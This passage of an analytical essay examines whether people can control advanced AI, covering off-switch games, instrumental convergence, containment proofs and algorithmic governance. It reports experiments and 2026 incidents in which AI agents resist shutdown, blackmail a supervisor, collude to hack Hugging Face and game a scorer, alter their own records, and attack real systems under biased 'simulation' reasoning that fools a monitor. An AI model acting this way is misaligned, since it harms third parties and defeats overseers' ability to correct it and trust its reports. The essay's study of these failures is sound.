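| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Error rate at which asking stops paying | What the robot does above that rate |
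|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | acts without asking |

The last two rows are a serious problem for controlling a superintelligence this way, because it would probably be very confident in its judgments and people would make many mistakes by comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Every human may be in the toddler's position compared with a superintelligence. If the machine is right about what is good for people, they might be fine, but they would be relying on its alignment and would no longer have control.

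The table makes harsher assumptions about human error than the original model, in which people err mainly when little is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls assumptions of this kind typically unrealistic and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

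Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't tell which action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about human wishes in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what people want, and then decide for itself.

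Most importantly, the robot in the game already aims at the human's good. The game shows how an aligned machine could remain correctable, which disproves the idea that every rational machine must resist its off switch, but someone still has to build a machine with that aim.

### Objections to instrumental convergence

Money would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people try to become billionaires. Gallow uses this example to separate two claims that Bostrom's definition combines: that resources would be useful to a machine if it had them, and that the machine will pursue them. The first may be true, but the second depends on what the machine would have to give up, the risks and what else it could do. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

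Gallow then tested the thesis on its own terms by supposing that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. In a single choice between any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them brings more resources. Three biases do appear in more complicated decisions:

- The machine tends to choose actions that leave less to chance.
- It tends to keep its present desires. In Gallow's simplest example, a machine that keeps them can later choose between two outcomes, while one that changes them will certainly get a fixed third outcome. It keeps them with probability ⅔, because the best of three random outcomes is twice as likely to be among the two.
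- It tends to make choices that leave it more choices later. If a machine can take one of five prizes but must take the first one now or give it up, it waits with probability ⅘, provided that it can later pick whichever of the others it likes best.

The third bias resembles Turner's result, but Gallow showed that it differs from a drive to survive. Suppose a machine can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans start with roulette, so a machine with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it will usually play. Gallow concluded that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

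Thorstad objects that catastrophe requires a machine to want power so much that it would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law as well as money. A machine can be misaligned without wanting power that much, for example by valuing green tea a little too highly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they give at least some weight to foreigners' welfare.

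Thorstad also found a problem with counting reward functions. Thorstad's example replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the machine can never leave and in which it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either engineers could easily fix the danger by offering every machine a Dreamland, or a sophisticated machine would treat all those states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to the machine's behaviour, which also weakens the argument that machines will avoid being off, because that argument relies on the same count.

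Thorstad made the point again with a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. If you shuffle the values this person gives to the outcomes, robbery ranks higher in half of the results. If you add blackmail and murder to the options, a crime ranks highest in most of them. This doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime, because upbringing doesn't shuffle values at random. He expects AI training to work in a similar way.

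Dreamland seriously weakens the theorems as predictions, but it barely affects the older, less formal argument. A machine that wants something in the outside world, such as a working factory, gains nothing from being switched off or from dreaming, and it can see this without counting states.

Gallow's assumption of random desires also supports the other side less than it seems to, because companies don't choose goals at random. They want systems that make money, win contracts, run long research projects and defend networks against attack, and resources and uninterrupted operation help with all of these. So real goals may give AI systems reason to seek power much more often than random ones would. Gallow rightly asked for careful empirical work on the desires that AI systems are likely to have, but the results may not be reassuring.

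The reply to Thorstad's bank example is that his restraint comes from values that nobody yet knows how to put reliably into a machine. Giving a machine some concern for people might not be enough either, since many people care about wild animals and still clear forests for farmland. States hold back partly because other states can retaliate, but a superintelligence might face no equal. Thorstad is right that none of this proves that machines will seek catastrophic power. But if many developers build many such systems, a single one that does could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

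Other philosophers have attacked individual links in the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it can't be failing to take the means to it. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader replied that people will probably build machines that judge the future by their present goals anyway, since humans roughly do this and no one has a good plan for useful machines that don't. This seems a good answer for practical purposes. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that two leading accounts are inadequate.

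### Yudkowsky and Soares on training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, defend the most pessimistic version of the view that control is very hard. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) puts it. Their argument doesn't assume that an AI's goals are chosen at random, so Gallow's results don't refute it.

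Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it, and the system ends up with whatever drives happened to produce those outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes. People ended up with a taste for sugar and sex instead, and once they were clever enough, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, an AI that behaves kindly in training might care about something that coincided with kindness there but no longer does once the AI has more options.

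Testing might not reveal that a system is dangerous. Developers can safely test a system only while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know what it will do once it is strong enough. A system that understood its situation would also have a reason to behave well until then. Yudkowsky thinks present methods can't meet even the minimal standard of producing a powerful system that will reliably refrain from killing everyone.

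Thorstad's most direct answer is that language models understand human values much better than the simple systems in the standard examples. Russell imagined a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects systems to misapply their goals less often as they train on a wider range of situations, much as people do with wider experience.

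That makes one old worry less plausible, because a system that understands language probably won't mistake a careless instruction for a complete statement of what people want. But it's weak evidence about the worry of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to know exactly what people meant and have no reason to care. What a chatbot says it would do in an imaginary case can't settle that, and the behaviour of models that act on their own is better evidence.

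Dog breeding is a more promising counterexample to the argument from evolution. Breeders selected for friendliness and mostly got it, so selection can produce roughly the intended character. Training should be even more precise, because engineers can specify billions of examples of what a system should do. But breeders start with an animal whose basic nature they already know, and dogs have never become more intelligent than their breeders. The comparison suggests that selection can work over a fairly wide range, but it doesn't show whether selection would still work far above human intelligence.

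A review in Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven because it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. This is a fair verdict on a book that predicts that everyone will die. The first question matters most to the case for early rules. On that question, the book's two authors have given a plausible mechanism for failure, while their critics have given reasons for hope but no method that anyone has shown to work.

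### The halting-problem proof

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical proof that control is impossible. The proof builds on the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. If one could, you could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

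Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm-checker, a program that examines any other program with its input and always answers correctly whether running it will harm humans. They show that it can't exist:

1. Take any program T and input I, and suppose you want to know whether T stops.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation from the world, and then does something that harms humans.
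3. The new program harms humans only if T stops, because otherwise it never gets to the harmful part.
4. Give the new program to the harm-checker. If it answers "harmful", T stops, and if it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The harm-checker has therefore solved the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program. Containing it would then require checking every possible program.

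The proof is valid, but it shows much less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't depend on intelligence. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and people use laptops safely without a perfect harm-checker. Alfonseca and colleagues mention smartphones in this context, but they doubt that the same practical safety would extend to a superintelligence.

The main gap in this argument is that the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, while engineers need to know about a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes this point and compares it with mathematics, where Pythagoras's theorem is provable even though no procedure can prove or disprove every statement. Engineers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Even if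 it could run them, it would presumably choose ones that help with its task.

Alfonseca and colleagues expected this reply and argue that checks on a restricted class of programs would be useless, because a superintelligence must take in the state of the world and deal with problems such as epidemics and climate change. But engineers can prove limits on a program even if it takes the whole world as input, for instance on which machines it may send commands to. A language model also does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, so it is certain to stop if its developer caps the number of words.

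Their example of the busy beaver now counts against their argument. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general method can identify all of them. They noted that no one had managed to analyze about 40 machines with five internal states. In 2024, an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains unsolvable, but patience and ingenuity were enough to settle these cases.

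A regulator can also avoid the theorem by accepting some false alarms. The theorem concerns a perfect harm-checker, which must approve every harmless program and stop every harmful one. A checker that may answer "don't know" is possible, and the regulator could license only the systems it passes. The simplest such checker would reject everything, which would be safe but useless. A better one would pass systems designed to be checkable and reject some harmless systems that weren't.

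The 2021 paper acknowledges that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that can be made as small as one likes but never zero. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version, has no such passage. A low average error rate is less reassuring here than in other technologies, because a superintelligence that wanted to get past a checker would look for exactly the cases that the checker gets wrong.

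Press accounts left out most of this. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, published by IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the paper's co-authors, reported that the team had shown control "would not be possible". The theorem is about perfect prediction, and people control many things they can't predict perfectly. The practical obstacles are much more serious. Nobody has defined harm precisely enough for a computer to check, or can yet verify how a neural network with many billions of parameters will behave in the real world. CSER grants that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

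### Yampolskiy's wider claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for more than a decade that people can't control a superintelligence, and the halting problem is only one of his reasons. In 2012 he advised never letting such an AI out of confinement. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) draws on several fields to argue that people can't fully predict what a smarter system will do, understand its explanations, or verify its software.

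Yampolskiy also asks what control would mean, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it decides where to go without any order. Each arrangement is safer than the last because the car uses more of its own judgment, but the passenger has less say. He concludes that no arrangement gives people both full safety and full control.

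This trade-off is real, and it also appears in the off-switch game when the human makes too many mistakes. Some of his other arguments don't establish that control is impossible. He points out that a machine can't obey the order "Disobey!", since obeying it would mean disobeying. A soldier can't obey it either, yet armies still have a good deal of control over their soldiers. The argument from the limits on prediction has a similar weakness. An average player can be sure of losing to Deep Blue without foreseeing its moves, and people who want to control an AI may need to predict only that it will stay within certain bounds. CSER's reply to Alfonseca and colleagues applies here too, because a limit on what people can know about systems in general needn't hold for one they design to be understood.

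Yampolskiy's best argument is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to build a superintelligence. He notes that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control one. Critics of his impossibility claims have shown that control may be possible, but they haven't met that burden. The possibility of control is a good reason to reject a ban that could never be lifted, but a developer who wants permission to build a superintelligence would need to show that people can control its particular system.

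## What does the behaviour of present AI systems show about control?

Developers can't yet show that they can control even the systems they already run. Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence came from staged experiments, in which researchers put a model in an awkward position and recorded what it did. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

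### Shutdown experiments

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines the most thorough of the staged experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems to fetch and solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

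The result is less startling than it sounds, because the models had been told to solve the problems and had no instructions about shutdown. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the researchers explained that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 percent when they said it took priority over "literally any other instruction".

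Thorstad considers this weak evidence of catastrophic risk. The experiment used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and almost all the persistent resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind removed the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a machine with an urge to survive. The models probably kept working because the order to stop was unclear. That still fits Russell's remark about fetching the coffee, which doesn't assume a survival instinct, but it is reassuring that a clear order was enough to make them comply.

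In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario is contrived, because it gives the model both a reason to threaten the supervisor and the means to do so. A model trained on a great deal of human fiction may also be continuing the story as a novelist would. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but it provides very little evidence of how often one would do so in real use.

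### The Hugging Face incident

The events of July 2026 are harder to dismiss as role-play, because the victims were real. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit flaws in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use one particular flaw to retrieve a secret string of text. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. It had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

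There are two main accounts of what followed. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It describes their six days of unpaid work at OpenAI.

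Many of the tasks were impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on these tasks caused most of the trouble. On July 8, one such agent found a way to leave messages on an internal service that the other agents could reach, and asked for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model powered about 95 percent of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public, powered the rest.

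Within hours, the agents had worked out the secret strings without solving the tasks. But they had also read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by simply submitting the strings.

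According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since agents with different tasks converged on the same means. The agents' behaviour fit the prediction of self-preservation less well. A number of them ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts because the results would help the others, although recruiters picked out agents with little left to lose.

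The agents' written reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. One noted that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face and paused, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, and more than 90 percent of them joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The ExploitGym instructions had clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw, but clear orders did not prevent the attack, although they had been enough in DeepMind's shutdown experiment.

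Wijk and colleagues found that some agents also altered the records of what they had done, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the alterations they found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, never about fooling people. They could not rule out having missed subtler alterations.

### Found and stopped?

Several experts thought the press made too much of the incident. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denied that the agent had "gone rogue". In his view, it had a job to do and cheated.

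People did stop the agents, but slowly. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, during training. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' traffic crashed the internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the tests. The attack on Hugging Face ended partly by luck. Many of the agents leading it stopped early on July 12, probably because an unrelated process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own research network until July 19, when another alert led the company to investigate.

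In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) blame OpenAI, arguing that the system did what the company had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces any norms. They would rely on ordinary corporate liability, which doesn't require a contested theory about machines escaping control.

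OpenAI's figures support much of this. In a later test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and software setup that ChatGPT uses. The company also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, but nobody had switched them on for the tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

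Tucker and colleagues are right that OpenAI is responsible and that known precautions would probably have prevented the attack. But their explanation of the agents' behaviour is very close to the theory of instrumental convergence, which never required malice or rebellion. Their explanation also leaves out OpenAI's finding that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training rewarded them, though nobody at the company wanted this. OpenAI seems to have been negligent in July and also to have had a misaligned model.

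### When a model treats the real world as a test

Testing a model before release is useful only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that the report for that year found that models have learned to tell safety tests from real use. The usual worry is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic has since found the opposite problem in models that did harm on the real internet while describing it in their reasoning as a simulation.

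Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, and later widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet connection, but the test was misconfigured and it did. In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

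In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mostly as operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

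The other models did somewhat better. An internal research model stopped its attack when it worked out that its target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation.

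Tucker and colleagues warn against treating a model's written reasoning as reliable evidence of its intentions. Anthropic's retraction supports that warning, although in this case taking the text at face value had made the model look more innocent than it was. The case also makes OpenAI's estimate about its monitors less reassuring. When Anthropic tested a new monitor of the same general kind on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, did catch the behaviour reliably.

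The Claude incidents were milder than OpenAI's in important ways. Every model worked alone, stuck to its task and made no attempt to hide what it had done. Newer models also seem to behave better. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so nobody knows how often they would do it in a real environment. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate independently.

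Anthropic's checks before release found no sign that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access for a test, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Is alignment research keeping up?

If AI can speed up research that makes models more capable, it might also speed up research that makes them safe. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents work as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

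Such training can only target failures that somebody has thought of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain. It says that how to design tests representative of a model's behaviour after release is an open research problem. It also reports that as models advance, cheating in training becomes harder to reduce and monitoring becomes harder to improve.

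The investigation at OpenAI shows what oversight may become. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could not have done this without AI, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators also admitted that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

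Both companies concede that they are behind on safety. Anthropic wrote that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance. It also reported that it could find no single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but that more alignment training made such reasoning less common. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models after the incident, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The pause shows that a company can slow down after an incident, at least for a few weeks.

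### Two scientific panels

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to a consensus statement on these questions. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The report came out in February, before the summer's incidents, and found that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, though they were getting better at working autonomously. Within months, Anthropic's experience bore out another of the report's findings, that tests before release do not always predict how a system behaves in the real world (CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*).

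The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions of the world, warned in its *Preliminary Report* in July that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, and that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only after it is too late to act. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, the news outlet Rudaw reported. The shutdown experiments show that little can be concluded from this resistance.

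In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel drew the immediate lesson that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

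The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct an autonomous system, keep it within limits or stop it. Control can be regained under that definition, so the panel's warning does not by itself support the claim that a loss would be permanent. The incident would probably count only as a deviation on the Apollo Research scale. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, according to its summary. The agreement between the two panels is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

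### From present systems to a superintelligence

The incidents strongly support the claim that control is unproven, since two of the leading companies failed to keep systems much weaker than a superintelligence within bounds. They also lend some support to the claim that control is very hard, but have no bearing on whether it is impossible.

How far a failure carries over to a superintelligence depends on its cause. Some of the behaviour in July came from confusion, and more capable systems may be less confused. A cleverer agent might have worked out that OpenAI's scorer did not check methods, and left Hugging Face alone. But it would probably still have submitted the stolen answers, and OpenAI might never have noticed. Where training rewards cheating, greater ability makes the cheating harder to detect without removing the incentive.

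The successes of July carry over less well to a superintelligence, because they depended on the agents' weaknesses. Investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents wrote down their plans in readable text and did little to disguise them, even while they tampered with other records. The attack was noisy, as the sceptics said, but one by a superintelligence might be harder to detect.

Even a low failure rate can produce many failures when many agents are running. If a model passes a thousand trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 20,000 agents would produce about 60 failures. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is a real achievement, but a company that also runs a hundred times as many agents would have as many failures as before. This arithmetic assumes that each agent fails independently.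 In July a single agent's request for help grew into a group of 1,200, so a low failure rate for agents working alone may be a poor guide to what thousands of them do together.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to a gap between systems weak enough to test safely and one strong enough to take over, and no experiment can close it. Researchers can still measure whether each generation behaves better than the last when given the same opportunities to misbehave, and whether pre-release tests predict later behaviour. With a superintelligence, those predictions would have to be right the first time. Anthropic's newer models did better in the reconstruction, but the company's pre-release tests had failed to predict what Mythos 5 would do.

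## Can people lose control by handing decisions to algorithms?

In the incidents of July 2026, AI agents got past limits that people had set for them. People can also lose control by giving it away. A government or a company may hand over one decision after another because a machine makes each one faster or more accurately, until nobody can run the institution without the machine. This can happen even if the machine doesn't seek power and isn't superintelligent.

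Writers on this danger use the word algocracy for a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit what people can decide. The sociologist A. Aneesh coined the word in research on labour migration and compared rule by code with rule by price and rule by law. Suppose a city wants fewer cars in its centre. It can charge a toll, ban cars and fine drivers who ignore the ban, or install a bollard that reads number plates and sinks only for cars on a list. A driver can pay the toll, or break the law and argue with a judge later, but a driver whose car isn't on the list can't argue their way past the bollard. The legal scholar Pedro Fortes (2021) explains in *Hasta la vista, baby* that in Aneesh's algocracy, a program automatically determines which actions are possible.

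### Danaher's argument

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), made the argument that most later writers respond to. He expressly set aside machines that seize power, and asked what happens when governments willingly use algorithms to decide matters such as whom to audit for tax. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
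2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher adapted this from the political philosopher David Estlund, who wrote about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good results make a decision legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejected this conclusion because citizens can demand reasons they can understand. Danaher replaced the experts with algorithms and thought the problem was probably worse, since an expert can at least try to explain.

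Someone who cares only about results will reject the first premise. Danaher answered that a court could get more accurate evidence by treating witnesses cruelly, but few people would call that legitimate. He didn't think only procedure mattered either, so lost participation is a harm to weigh against better results. That is why he wrote of a threat and did not claim that every algocracy is illegitimate.

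His main illustration of the second premise is an Amazon warehouse. People used to store goods in an order that made sense to them, with books in one place and kitchen appliances in another. Amazon's "chaotic storage" system gives every item a barcode and sends it to whichever shelf has room. When a customer buys something, the algorithm plots a route for the worker who collects it. The method wastes less space, and everyone understands its purpose, but nobody can find anything without the software. In a warehouse with a million storage places, a worker who checked one every five seconds would need about a month of non-stop searching, on average, to find an item. The workers could switch the system off at any time, but they would have to put the goods back in their old order before they could do their jobs.

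Danaher expected public decisions to go the same way, and he thought a rough idea of how a system works would not be enough. Someone facing an audit should be able to examine the factors that led to it, not just know that the system picks likely tax evaders. Three things make this kind of transparency hard to achieve. Companies protect their software as a trade secret, and agencies keep theirs secret so that people can't cheat it. Systems that learn from data form their own rules, which even their programmers often can't explain. And each program runs on top of many others, so understanding one of them isn't enough to understand the result.

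The argument is less convincing when you compare algorithms with real bureaucracies. Most taxpayers never knew how human inspectors chose whom to audit and took no part in the choice. Danaher admitted that people already defer to experts, but saw this as a compromise they should overcome if they could. So his first premise also counts against much of ordinary government. Algorithms may well make matters worse, but the argument doesn't show by how much.

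### Four remedies

Danaher didn't want governments to give up algorithms. Tax offices are short of staff, and in some fields algorithms predict better than human experts. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can also protect minorities, because it leaves less room for officials' prejudices. Danaher noted that programmers can build the same prejudices into code, but he thought careful design might reduce them. He therefore considered four ways to keep the benefits without shutting people out of decisions, but doubted that any would work.

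European data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Danaher objected that human review is impossible when nobody can follow the algorithm's reasoning. If only specialists can follow it, citizens and courts must take their word for it, and rule by algorithm (algocracy) becomes rule by experts (epistocracy).

Workload is another difficulty. If an agency makes a million decisions a year and a reviewer spends half an hour on each, it needs about 300 full-time reviewers. If it has only ten, they can spend about a minute on each decision.

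Even a reviewer with plenty of time may have good reason to defer to an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm gets 95 percent of yes-or-no decisions right, a reviewer working alone gets 85 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the reviewer is right only 23 percent of the time. If the algorithm improves to 99 percent, that falls to 5 percent. A conscientious reviewer who knows these figures will approve whatever the algorithm proposes, unless the reviewer has information the algorithm lacks. Human error, which gave a confident machine a reason to ignore the human in the off-switch game, can therefore also give the human a reason to defer.

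**Human enhancement.** Drugs or implants might make citizens clever enough to understand the systems that govern them. In 2013 Danaher defended such enhancement as a way to make public decisions more legitimate, but by 2016 he thought it would not solve this problem. Modest enhancement would raise more people to the level of today's cleverest, which would help against rule by experts. But even the cleverest people can't follow a system that sorts billions of pieces of data.

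Some writers want citizens to record officials as thoroughly as officials record them. This would give people evidence of how officials treated them, but it wouldn't help them understand a decision that came from many interacting programs.

**Personal AI partners.** Everyone could have an AI assistant that explains the other algorithms. Danaher objected that the benefits of data go mainly to whoever holds the most of it, and that people would depend on the companies that made their assistants. His best evidence came from chess, where teams of humans and computers played better than either alone when he wrote. The strongest human players did not make the best partners, because they overruled the computer too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Danaher also considered merging people with machines, but found it too speculative to rely on.

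The idea of personal AI partners has held up best, because ordinary people now have assistants that can explain a tax rule or draft an appeal. But the investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on AI to read the agents' transcripts, and the AI made errors they didn't notice for some time. A citizen with less time and expertise would probably notice fewer such errors.

Danaher's best hope was that the law would restrict governments to systems that the most able people can understand, and that enhancement would then give everyone else the same ability. He was pessimistic about getting the enhancement technology in time. He also warned that a requirement to use understandable systems may be very difficult to introduce "after-the-fact", once opaque ones dominate a field. This warning resembles step 4 of the argument for early rules, that rules made afterwards would come too late, though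 he made no prediction about superintelligence.

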